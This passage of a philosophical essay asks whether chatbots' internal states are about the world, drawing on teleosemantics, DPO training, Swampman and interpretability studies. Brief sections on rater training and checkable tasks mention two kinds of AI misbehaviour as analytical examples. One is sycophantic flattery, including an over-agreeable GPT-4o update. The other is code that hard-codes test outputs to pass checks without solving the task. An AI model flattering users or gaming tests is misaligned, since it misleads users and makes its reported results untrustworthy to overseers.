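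*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. The evidence comes from another experiment by Nanda, in which a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. Numbers wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

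By then it had learned to treat numbers as angles. A number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and the network combines the angles for a and b using formulas such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and its neighbour 14 would score 0.998, too close to distinguish reliably. With k = 40, the score for 14 would be about −0.61, but some other wrong answers would score nearly 1. The network adds the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scores high for all five.

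This is a convincing example of a network finding a rule instead of storing a table. Nanda's group confirmed it by disabling the parts that computed the rule and, separately, everything else. It is less clear whether this counts as understanding. The network can't do anything else with numbers, such as count or compare them, and Beckmann and Queloz say understanding consists in connections of that kind. Large language models are better candidates because they have many more connections to draw on, but their arithmetic is less tidy.

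### Several mechanisms at once

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs several calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, while others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Similarly, when the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of several sports, while the name separately raises the probability of basketball.

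Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised phrases to general rules. They cite a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues that partly separated memorisation from general rules. Removing the weights that affect a model's performance on only a few texts, while keeping those that affect it on almost every text, suppressed its recitation of memorised text and its answers to factual questions but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

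Cruder mechanisms in a network can also outweigh a good one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly handles the logical form of an argument. But the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when it concluded that some apples are institutions than when it concluded that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are.

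According to Beckmann and Queloz, people use shortcuts too, but can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think this is why we can trust someone who understands a subject, and why a model's correct answers don't justify the same trust. They probably overstate the difference between people and models. They support it mainly with what philosophers and scientists say about the aims of inquiry, but people are more willing to accept a bad argument when they like its conclusion. Their evidence about models also concerns how a model produces a single answer, but a model that writes out its working can check an estimate against an exact calculation before it replies.

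A model can represent things even if it uses several mechanisms. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we shouldn't expect a network to have only one kind of representation, and researchers can test each candidate separately. But if a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, finding that it has an internal state for Texas doesn't show that this state produced the answer, since a direct path from Dallas to Austin might have been enough.

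## Chatbots trained on human ratings and what training selects for

Harding's test for misrepresentation depends on a task that a researcher has chosen, but the frog seems to make mistakes even though nobody chose a task for it. According to teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on what past selection or learning favoured, so the frog's past determines what counts as a mistake. If the theory applies to chatbots, what their states are about depends largely on how developers trained them.

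### Why the bee is a mistake

Flies and bees make the same cells in the frog's visual system fire, so a causal link alone can't make it a mistake for the frog to snap at a bee. In 1981, Fred Dretske proposed a stricter link, on which a state carries the information that a fly is present only if, under certain background conditions, the state guarantees that one is. But as Goldstein and Levinstein note, this rules out error, since a state can't carry the information that there is a fly when there isn't one. If the state only has to make a fly more likely, it carries too much information, because the firing also makes it more likely that it is summer and that a pond is nearby.

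The frog's ancestors snapped at many things but got a meal only from the edible ones, and the frogs that ate well left more offspring with the same wiring. So flies help to explain why today's frogs have these cells, and bees don't. Biologists reason the same way about hearts. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping kept our ancestors alive. A heart that stops beating still has that function but fails to perform it. Likewise, the frog's cells can have the function of tracking flies even while they respond to a bee.

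Something can have a function of this kind, called an etiological function, even if it rarely performs it. Ruth Millikan points out that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, though that is their function. A chatbot that is often wrong about a subject might therefore still have states that are about that subject.

Philosophers who accept all this disagree about what the frog's state is about. Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), starts from how the rest of the animal uses it. The tongue and stomach respond to the firing by snapping and swallowing, which helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. So the firing means roughly that there is food there, and it is false when a lead pellet triggers it. Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), starts from what the visual system can detect. Its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things. On her account, the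 firing is accurate when a bee triggers it, even though the bee is a bad meal. It would be inaccurate if a large, still leaf triggered it.

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), appeals to what an individual animal learns. Suppose a bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and avoids such butterflies from then on. An inner state that had only indicated monarchs now controls the bird's behavior, and does so because it indicated them. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Dretske, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If the bird met only monarchs while it was learning, the state misrepresents a harmless lookalike that the bird later avoids.

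In Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, a system can get the function of producing some result through evolution, learning from feedback, or helping an individual to survive. The content of its states then depends on which facts those states had to track for the system to produce that result. Dretske's and Shea's accounts are the most relevant to language models because these models learn but don't reproduce.

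### Selected for predicting text

Patrick Butlin raised the main difficulty in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), arguing that language models can't represent the concrete objects people talk about because they perform only linguistic tasks. When a model in pre-training predicts "Canberra", it succeeds if the next word in the text is "Canberra", even if the Australian parliament meets somewhere else. An internal state that helps with this prediction seems to have the function of tracking a word.

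Butlin was more hopeful about chatbots, because a chatbot can have tasks that concern the world outside the text. He also thought chatbots could share people's concepts of things that chatbots never perceive, as ordinary speakers in Putnam's example share the experts' concept of a beech.

Coelho Mollo and Millière develop a similar thought in much more detail. They circulated a first version of their paper in 2023 and published a revised one in February 2026. In the revised version, an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

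1. It carries information about that thing, through causal connections that may be long and indirect.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Australia's parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927, and people have written about it in newspapers, atlases and elsewhere ever since. Had it stayed in Melbourne, they would have written different sentences, and a model trained on those would have different weights. Even word order can reflect events in the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's coming, seeing and conquering in the order they happened.

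The model's connection to Canberra goes through people, as does most people's connection to quarks. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a text-only model depends on people completely, and that this makes it substantially different from any animal.

Butlin's objection applies to the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token. The ultimate functions are whatever training selects the model to achieve by predicting tokens, much as a muscle in the frog's tongue contracts in order to catch food. If developers select for true answers, success depends on the state of the world, and the model's states that produce those answers can acquire the function of tracking the world.

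### One rating, worked through

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers where a person has marked one as better. In their simplified version, the raters care only about factual accuracy.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 40 percent and "Sydney" 60 percent. The rater prefers "Canberra". The developers keep a frozen copy of the model, so that training can measure how far the working copy has moved from it. Let *r* be the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" in the working copy, divided by the same odds in the frozen one. The loss for this pair of answers is

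ln(1 + r^(−β)),

where β is a setting that determines how much a given shift in the odds counts.

At the start the two copies are identical, so *r* = 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Gradient descent changes the weights to raise *r*. Suppose that, after some updates, the model gives "Canberra" 60 percent and "Sydney" 40 percent. The odds have risen from 2/3 to 3/2, which makes *r* 2.25, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to about 0.37. The push on the odds also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.31, because there is less left to correct. In Oakland University's *DPO Demo*, an interactive toy version in which each answer has one adjustable number, the push is also strongest while the model prefers the wrong answer.

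In a real network, the update slightly changes a huge number of weights, each according to how much it affects the two answers, rather than adjusting a single number for "Canberra". Suppose two internal states influence the choice. One is active for cities that people write about a lot and favours Sydney, while the other is active for seats of government and favours Canberra. The update weakens the first state's influence and strengthens the second's. The same happens when raters prefer Ankara to Istanbul and Ottawa to Toronto. Eventually the second state controls the model's answers about capitals because it carries information about which cities are capitals. On this theory, it now has the function of carrying that information, so if it is ever active for Sydney, it misrepresents Sydney.

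Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends heavily on that description of the second state, but the state could equally be active for whatever cities atlases list as capitals, and the ratings would have strengthened it just as much. As with the frog, Neander and Millikan's views lead to different answers. On Neander's view, what the state represents depends on what the network can detect, and a text-only network detects patterns in text. On Millikan's, it depends on what made the answers successful, which was that Canberra is the capital. The argument therefore works better with Millikan's version of teleosemantics than with Neander's.

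The state for capitals probably existed before anyone rated an answer, because it is useful for prediction too. That needn't undermine the argument, since a trait can persist for a different reason than it arose. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but birds have kept flight feathers because they fly. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help to produce true answers persist through fine-tuning *because* they carry the relevant information. But if a state would have survived the ratings unchanged whatever information it carried, fine-tuning hasn't selected it for anything. The argument therefore covers only states that the ratings would have weakened if those states had led to false answers.

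Raters can check only a tiny fraction of what a model has stored. They may never have asked about Palau, whose capital is Ngerulmud. Millikan deals with such cases using the example of a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. Even on a tablecloth unlike anything its ancestors met, its skin is supposed to match. In the same way, ratings of answers about Turkey and Canada could give a general mechanism for capitals its function, and that function would set a standard of correctness for the state the mechanism produces for Palau. But this requires the network to have such a mechanism. If it has a separate memorised phrase for each country, ratings of answers about Turkey don't set a standard of correctness for its state about Palau.

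### Recordings, cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Tracking the board helps a network make better predictions, so training Othello-GPT for prediction favoured a state that tracks the board, even though nobody rewarded tracking itself. They think this is most plausible in formal domains such as board games, where the position strictly determines which moves are legal. Facts about Australia determine what people write about it much less strictly, because people's interests and mistakes also affect what they write. But the difference seems to be one of degree. If training for prediction can select for tracking a board, it is hard to see why training to predict the text of a good atlas couldn't select for tracking capitals.

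Their imagined network trained on recordings of people's lives is meant to separate reference from the senses. Training scores it only on how well it predicts the next few seconds of a recording, just as pre-training scores a language model on predicting the next token. If success at that kind of prediction isn't enough to connect a language model with coconuts, it isn't enough when the data is sensory either.

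By Coelho Mollo and Millière's own argument from board games, though, this network might do rather well. Suppose a coconut rolls behind a hut. A state that tracks the hidden coconut would help the network predict when the coconut will come out the other side. Training might select that state for the same reason that it selected Othello-GPT's record of the board. So the example supports only the claim that sensory data alone doesn't explain reference, not the stronger claim that such a network would fail to refer to coconuts. The weaker claim is enough for them to say that images aren't sufficient. They say that images aren't necessary either, because a text-only chatbot trained on ratings can meet both conditions.

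This leads Coelho Mollo and Millière to rank real systems in an unexpected order. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for reference even though it receives images, because its training rewards only the matching. SayCan, a Google system, uses a language model to break a request into steps that a robot can carry out. The model's weights stay the same whether the robot succeeds or fails, so they think the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

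They judge newer robots differently. Google's Gemini Robotics and the π models from the company Physical Intelligence learn from images, instructions and records of movement together. If a state in such a system helps a gripper close on a cup, it survives training because it tracks where the cup is. So a body matters when training connects the system's states with what the body achieves.

### What raters actually reward

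In Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified case, the raters prefer whichever answer is true, whereas real raters prefer the one they believe to be true and also like answers that are clear, polite and flattering. A sceptic can therefore say that fine-tuning selects states for tracking approval.

Honest mistakes by raters weaken the argument mainly when most raters share them. Suppose that 80 percent of raters know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the rest think it is Sydney. The model has no information about who will rate its answer, so it earns the most approval by answering "Canberra". As long as different raters are wrong about different things, their errors mostly cancel out, and accurate answers earn the most approval. When most raters share a misconception, the ratings reward the false answer.

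Flattery is harder to deal with, because the prompt often shows which answer would please the user. If a user writes "I'm sure it's Sydney, am I right?", agreeing may earn a better rating than correcting them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. A model can also please people by avoiding claims, as InstructGPT did on the truthfulness test that Titus discusses.

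People's opinions are part of the world, so this objection does not imply that the system's states are only about text. If a state had the function of tracking what raters will accept, it would be about raters, and it would misrepresent them whenever the model misjudged what they wanted. The objection changes what the state is about without showing that it is about nothing. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to show that a chatbot's word "Canberra" is connected with Canberra.

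A trained model probably has some states that track facts and others that track what users believe. It has to register what a user thinks a country's capital is in order to flatter them by agreeing, but it also has to register the actual capital to be useful to everyone else. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped ours. For example, a state might track whether a claim is "true, or close enough that nobody will complain", a category people have no word for.

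### Gradient descent and natural selection

The frog's cells acquired their function because frogs with different wiring competed, and some left more descendants than others. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, which doesn't compete with other networks or reproduce. If functions require reproduction, a language model's states have no functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language model training satisfies the teleosemantic requirement of a selective, evolution-like process. Dretske's theory gives them some support, since in his example a single bird's inner state acquires a function through the bird's own learning. In both reproduction and learning, a state is there because of what it does. This is also true of gradient descent, which strengthens a connection because doing so reduces error, so the connection's effects explain its strength.

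Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, resembles trial and error more closely. In pre-training, the network never tries out alternative answers, and the algorithm calculates what a slight change to the network would do. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out several answers and training favours the ones that did better, which is closer to the bird's experience with the monarch. A philosopher who insists that functions come from real successes, not calculated ones, therefore has a reason to take reinforcement learning more seriously than pre-training.

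Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary, worries that the theory is too permissive. He points out that engineers also tune an oven's temperature controller for successful behaviour, and asks how this differs from training a chatbot, since humans judge the success in both cases. The most natural answer is that the difference may be small. A state in the oven controller might well represent the temperature, in teleosemantics' undemanding sense of the word. Anyone who finds that absurd will want a richer theory, but that theory will still have to allow that a frog can represent things.

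### Cojocariu's objections

Cojocariu, writing in May 2026, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures without language, whose states evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. He thinks the theory no longer explains anything when applied to a system that training selects for linguistic adequacy. He adds that a model gets its connection with the world secondhand from its raters, and that its causal links to things are inherited, unlike a frog's close contact with a fly.

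The point about raters is less damaging than it sounds, because a person can set the standard for training without their interpretation supplying the content of the resulting states. A trainer decides when a guide dog has done well, but the dog's states are still about kerbs. However, the dog also encounters kerbs itself. A text-only model gets its information from text that people wrote, and people also judge its answers.

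A physics student is in a somewhat similar position. She learns about quarks from books, an examiner marks her answers, and she never knowingly encounters a quark, yet her thoughts are about quarks. Cojocariu could reply that she can understand the books only because she has spent her life among tables, apples and other people. On his view, grounding is something living organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them, and simple creatures have it even if they represent nothing. If he is right, neither ratings nor an intermediate state for Texas could give a model grounding. But this is a rival theory of grounding, and the student's case doesn't decide between the two theories, because she has had both the encounters and the schooling.

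Cojocariu also has an argument about philosophy itself. He says that the other four notions of grounding on Coelho Mollo and Millière's list are only concepts *about* grounding, descriptions of how some representations relate to others. Referential grounding is supposed to be actual grounding, but he thinks they can offer only another description, because language can produce nothing else. This argument proves too much. A textbook account of digestion is also only a description, yet it can be true of a stomach. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some models meet the two conditions, not that stating the conditions connects a model with the world.

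Cojocariu is more convincing when he concludes that no purely linguistic test could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. A chatbot with either one could name every capital correctly. This conclusion is consistent with teleosemantics, on which the difference lies in how the system came to give those answers.

### Checkable tasks and tools

When a program checks a model's answers, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A model trained to write code, for example, can be rewarded when the code runs correctly. This removes the problem of flattery and fits the teleosemantic account well, since the states that survive training are those that help produce working programs. It also limits what those states can be about. A machine can check a sum or a sorting program by itself, but to check an answer about Canberra it needs a reference answer, which a person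 has normally written.

Checkers also miss some errors. Suppose a model has to write a function that doubles a number, and the test runs it on 2, 5 and 9. A function that only stores the outputs 4, 10 and 18 passes, even though it can't double any other number. If training rewards enough solutions like that, it selects states for tracking what passes the test, just as careless ratings select states for tracking what raters like.

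Tools put a model in a situation closer to the frog's. An agent tidying a folder can list its files, delete one, and list them again, so what it reads next depends on what it has just done. If training rewards a tidy folder, it can favor a state because that state tracks which files remain. The link between the state and the folder doesn't have to pass through a writer or rater. This partly answers Cojocariu's complaint about inherited links, but a folder is a small part of the world, and tracking files is still far from having states about coconuts.

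Tools also make it less clear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. Suppose an agent writes "capital: Canberra" in a file and reads it back a week later to answer a question. The weights haven't changed and no activation has lasted that long, so for that week the file was the only record of what the agent had found out. One can ask whether the note has only derived intentionality, as Dennett did about a written shopping list and a memorised one.

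## Swampman and whether history matters to content

If past selection or learning gives a state its content, two systems could be physically identical while only one of them had states about anything. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined such a pair. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, returns the greetings of Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

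Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, since he has never met them, and can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", since he never learned the word. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. But he didn't conclude that an object made by accident, or by engineers, could never think. He thought Swampman just needed time to build up a history with the things around him.

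Ruth Millikan had told a similar story in 1984, but she was worried about the duplicate's lack of ancestors. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues that thought requires both an evolutionary history, which gives a brain its functions, and a personal history, which connects particular thoughts with particular things.

### Does Swampman think?

Many philosophers find this absurd. Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, reports an informal survey of colleagues who want a naturalistic account of content, in which Swampman was the main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, illustrates the objection's appeal by imagining that someone asks Swampman whether he would rather prowl swamps for a steady wage or risk a career in philosophy. Swampman would weigh the benefits against the job market and give a thoughtful answer, and if that counts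 as thinking, then thinking doesn't require a history.

Millikan replies that no part of Swampman has a purpose. An organ that focuses light for no purpose isn't an eye, and Swampman's brain no more has the function of thinking than the function of making good soup. So nothing in his head can work correctly or incorrectly, and his states can't be true or false. Karen Neander offers an explanation for why we resist this conclusion. In nature, anything so intricately organised has come from natural selection or some other design process, so we habitually attribute functions to such things, which misleads us about Swampman.

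The habit probably isn't the whole explanation, because people also imagine that Swampman is conscious. If experience depends only on a body's present physical state, Swampman sees red when he looks at a tomato. It then seems to him that something red is there, which looks like a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) describes two replies. Neander and David Papineau hold that a creature could be conscious without having states about anything. Fred Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present state. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske held that all mental facts are facts about what information inner states have the function of providing. On this view, Swampman has no experiences because his inner states have no such functions.

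Other defenders of teleosemantics reply that the story doesn't bear on the theory. Millikan and Neander think that a Swampman with thoughts is imaginable but impossible, like water that isn't H₂O. People in 1700 could easily imagine such water, but that was no evidence about what water is. Papineau allows that a Swampman with thoughts may be possible, but says that teleosemantics is a theory only of what thoughts are in the actual world. This concedes more than it seems to, because if a creature with no history could have thoughts, then having thoughts can't simply *be* having states with the right history, and the theory hasn't explained what having thoughts is.

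Millikan also asks why we should expect psychology to apply to Swampman. Dissecting one frog can teach us about others because frogs share ancestors and selection keeps them alike. She calls a group a "real kind" if its members resemble one another for a good reason like this. Davidson belongs to one real kind with his readers, the human species, and to another with Swampman, since the two have the same inner structure. But no single explanation accounts for the resemblance between Swampman and the readers, so he isn't an example of what psychologists study.

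Richmond accepts that this defeats Swampman as a counterexample but thinks the case has another use. Suppose a student believes that explanations in quantum mechanics depend on conscious observers. A teacher could describe a physics laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without consciousness, where the same explanations would still work. The example shows that consciousness contributes nothing to the explanations, whether or not such a universe is possible. Researchers reason similarly when they disable part of an animal's brain and find that it performs a task as well as before. Swampman lets us remove history and check whether explanations in cognitive science still work.

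Some explanations of Davidson's behavior clearly apply equally to Swampman, such as an explanation of how signals from his eyes guide his hand to a cup. But if Swampman goes to the cupboard where Davidson kept the cups and finds one, his inner state doesn't explain his success in the same way. Davidson's memory was accurate because he had seen the cups there, whereas Swampman's was accurate by luck.

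### Weights from coin tosses

A trained language model is easier to duplicate by chance than a person, at least in principle, because its weights are a file of numbers. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits. Someone tosses a coin 16 billion times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and produces exactly that file. The chance of this is 1 in 2^16,000,000,000, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Millikan mentions biologists who object to Swampman because large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when you throw the ingredients together. This objection doesn't apply to the coin tosses, since every sequence is as likely as any other.

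When the file runs on an ordinary computer, it gives the same answers as the chatbot, including "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia. Most people are less inclined to think that the file is conscious than that Swampman is, so the file is a cleaner test of whether content needs a history.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the coin-flip model's state for Canberra isn't about Canberra because it meets neither of their two conditions. No training selected it, and it has no causal link to Canberra, since the coins would have landed the same way wherever Australia's parliament sat.

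The causal condition still allows a chance-made network to carry information about its current input, but not about Australia. If the coins had produced Othello-GPT, its activations would still track the board, because the network computes the position from the moves it receives. Of the five conditions on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a chance-made network meets three exactly as well as the trained network does: its states affect its behaviour, support the same patterns of reasoning and have the same structure. It only partly meets the condition on information and fails the one on selection.

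Richmond's test gives a mixed result here too. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, through an intermediate state for Texas, would apply equally well to a duplicate created by chance. But it doesn't explain why the model's links between cities and states match the real ones. The trained model's links match because it learned from what people wrote about Texas, while nothing explains the match in the duplicate.

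The duplicate might acquire content later, as Davidson thought Swampman could. Abram Demski's post *teleosemantics and swampman* suggests that Swampman's brain would start adjusting his thoughts to his surroundings at once. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the duplicate wouldn't learn in that way. But its owner might have many chance-made files, delete those that get capitals wrong, and keep this one because it gets them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin Garson's proposal that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection, even if nothing reproduces. On that view, the file's states could acquire functions even if its weights never changed.

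### A network that nobody trained

AI systems can already produce working networks without training them. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a 9 × 9 board and asked for the weights of a network that could play. Claude wrote 1.48 million parameters without training or running the network. The network won between 85 and 94 percent of 128 games against each of three trained opponents, though these were fairly weak. Claude also edited a controller that had never got a simulated car up a hill to its flag. After one round of changes to the weights, the controller succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

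The Go network has a history even though it was never trained. If Claude set up one of its units to detect stones in danger of capture, the unit is there because of what it does. Millikan allows a new thing to get a function from the mechanism that produced it, so the network's functions might come from those that training gave Claude. Nicholas Shea's account allows functions that come from design. A historical theory therefore needn't treat the network like the coin-toss file, and a lack of training is not a reliable sign that a system lacks content.

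### Copies, imitators and new tasks

A historical theory can easily account for exact copies. A company may run thousands of copies of one chatbot, and each has its weights because training gave them to the original. The copies inherit functions much as a newborn's heart does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson, because a copy would have a relevant history.

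Suppose a copy of the trained model's weights and the identical file produced by coin tosses are stored on separate, unlabelled drives. The two models would answer every question alike. If historical theories are right, only one of them has states about Canberra, and examining the drives could not reveal which. This is coherent, since two burns can look the same when only one is a sunburn. But we attribute content to a system partly to explain what it does, and these two systems do the same things.

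Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, is harder to judge. Suppose the older model, the "teacher", wrongly says that the capital of Palau is Koror, which it was until 2006. Training rewards the new model, the "student", for giving the same answer. If the student instead generalises from other material and answers "Ngerulmud", it fails to match its teacher but gets the capital right. Whether its inner state is in error depends on whether training selected that state to track the teacher's answers or the actual capital.

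A 2026 conference abstract, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, argues that states in a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. By the same reasoning, a student model's states would represent what its teacher model says. A defender of content about the world could answer that the teacher says "Canberra" because its own training favoured true answers, so the student's state exists, indirectly, because it fits the facts. This is more convincing if developers discard the teacher's false answers before training the student. Otherwise, the student's training selects only for agreement with the teacher. The student might then have the same inner mechanism and give the same answers as its teacher, while its states were about something else.

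People also use models for tasks that nobody trained them to do. For example, a travel company might use a model that has had only pre-training to answer questions about capitals. Asked for the capital of Australia in the style of a careless web forum, the model answers "Sydney", which may be a good prediction of the text that would follow but is the wrong answer for a customer. A historical theory counts this as an error only if pre-training had already given the model's states the function of tracking capitals, whereas the company would say that something had gone wrong either way.

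### What the parts do now

Functionalists avoid these complications by identifying a mental state with the causal role it plays now. On their view, the coin-toss file produces states with the same contents as the chatbot's because they play the same roles, and the missing labels don't matter.

Millikan thinks a thought's present role can't determine what it is about. In her view, one of Swampman's states isn't about Davidson's wife just because Davidson's wife would trigger it. The wife's sister might trigger it too, if Swampman saw her in the garden, and so might a lookalike from Australia who moved to Berkeley. His state for rabbits would also respond to the mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. To exclude these cases, a functionalist has to say which conditions are normal, and Swampman has no past conditions to serve as the standard.

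The coin-toss file has the same problem on a larger scale. It could match both a model trained on Earth and one trained on Twin Earth, and its inner workings don't determine which planet's liquid its word "water" refers to. A functionalist can say that "water" refers to whatever is in the rivers where people are using the model. But then moving the file to Twin Earth would change what its states are about.

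Demski distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure only makes them look optimised, and regards the choice between the two as fairly open. Accepting structure alone has the drawback that particles of gas which happened to spell "1+1=2" would mean something. James Diacoumis replied that one can attribute meaning to Swampman but not to the gas, because Swampman has mechanisms that produce inner states and others that use them, and the gas has neither. The same distinction separates the model made by chance, which has such mechanisms, from a sentence that ants happen to leave in the sand.

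Robert Cummins's 1975 account also defines a part's function by what it does now. We explain what a complex system can do by dividing it into parts, and each part's function is what it contributes to that ability. On this account, Claude's internal state for Texas has the function of helping it get from "Dallas" to "Austin", whatever the state's history.

Error is the weak point of this account. Suppose a fault alters the weights so that Dallas activates the state for California and the model answers "Sacramento". We can analyse the altered system just as well as the original. The link from Dallas to California contributes to the altered system's ability to say "Sacramento", so on this account nothing has malfunctioned. Some supporters of Cummins reply that a malfunction is a statistically unusual performance. But a fault in the original file would appear in every copy and so be typical of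 them, and a model made by chance might be the only one of its kind, with no others to compare it to.

### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, another abstract from 2026, proposes functions that depend on people's purposes. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and states their contents.) A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only predicting text. A component's function is then whatever it does that helps the system achieve this purpose.

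In the abstract, Roman concrete is an example of how a component can have a function its makers don't know about. The concrete is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have known this, but according to the abstract, forming these structures was still the minerals' function, since it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. Likewise, a state inside a chatbot can have the function of tracking capitals even if nobody has ever found it. The example is a reply to the obvious objection that engineers can't have intended most parts of a neural network to do anything, since they don't know what those parts do.

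The abstract sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI:

1. **Normativity.** There must be something a part is supposed to do, so that a part which fails is malfunctioning and not just playing a different role. Cummins's account doesn't provide this.
2. **Misrepresentation.** A state whose function is to carry certain information must be able to fail at it, and so to misrepresent.
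3. **Explanatory relevance.** The functions must suit the purposes of researchers who study a model's internal states, which are mostly to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use it for.

Historical functions also meet the first two requirements, so the case for deployment functions rests on explanatory relevance. The case is good when the travel company wants to know why its model gets capitals wrong, not what pre-training rewarded. It is weaker when the aim is to predict failures. If a model learned to write code that passes tests without solving the problem, a researcher who knows what training rewarded can better predict what will go wrong.

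The table shows what each account implies about a state that, in the original chatbot, represents Canberra as the capital of Australia.

| | Past selection | Present causal role | Cummins's functions | Deployment functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance-made weights** | No content at first | Same content as the original | Same role, but no clear notion of error | No content until someone uses the model |
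| **Exact copy** | Same content | Same content | Same role, but no clear notion of error | Same content if the use is the same |
| **Model trained on another's outputs** | Possibly about the other model's answers | Same content if it works the same way | Same role if it works the same way | Same content if it works the same way and has the same use |
| **Model with a new task** | Content stays as training left it | No change, unless surroundings count | Depends on the ability under analysis | Content can change with the task |

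### Content that depends on users

Deployment functions give appealing results, but the content they provide may be only derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original intentionality is circular if the functions it relies on depend on anyone's intentions. A chatbot whose states are about capitals because customers ask it about capitals is much like the drinks machine that came to track quarter-balboas when it was moved to Panama. Wheeler, who traces the meaning of ChatGPT's answers to its designers' intentions, accepts this and calls the reference of its names derivative.

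This makes the dependence on users sound more complete than it is. Users decide what a chatbot is for, but not how its parts contribute, just as the Romans didn't decide how their minerals would crystallise. Someone who asks a chatbot for plausible wrong answers to a quiz question still relies on the state that tracks the real capital, because the chatbot has to avoid giving that capital as an answer. So the state could keep its content even if people used the chatbot for quite different purposes.

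The historical account also involves human purposes, since people rate a model's answers. But their preferences changed the weights, and those changes remain even if the raters lose interest. A function that comes from deployment needn't leave any trace in the system. If someone found the coin-toss file, used it as a chatbot for a year and then stopped, its states would gain content and lose it again with no change to the weights.

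An engineer trying to fix the travel company's model can accept that. It matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has beliefs of its own, unless Dennett is right that human intentionality is derived too. Demski also doubts the distinction between original and derived intentionality, since gradient descent shaped the model, people devised gradient descent, and evolution shaped people.

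The proposal also requires someone who already has intentions. Claude designed Kundu's Go network, so the network may owe its functions to Claude's intentions, if Claude has any. Even if Claude has none, the network still has a purpose, because Kundu wanted it to win at Go.

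## Truth probes and the search for beliefs inside models

A state inside a chatbot can have the function of tracking Australia's capital without being a belief about it. A model that reads "Suppose Sydney were the capital of Australia" may well represent Sydney as the capital, but it need not believe this, just as a person can imagine it without believing it. A belief is a representation that its owner takes to be true. It also fits with the owner's other beliefs, so someone who believes that Canberra is the capital will normally deny that Sydney is. And it guides action, so if that person wants to see the parliament, they might book a flight to Canberra.

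Researchers looking for beliefs inside a model usually start by giving it true and false statements and training a probe to predict from its activations whether each one is true. If the model internally represents statements as true or false, and uses that representation to generate text, the representation is a good candidate for belief.

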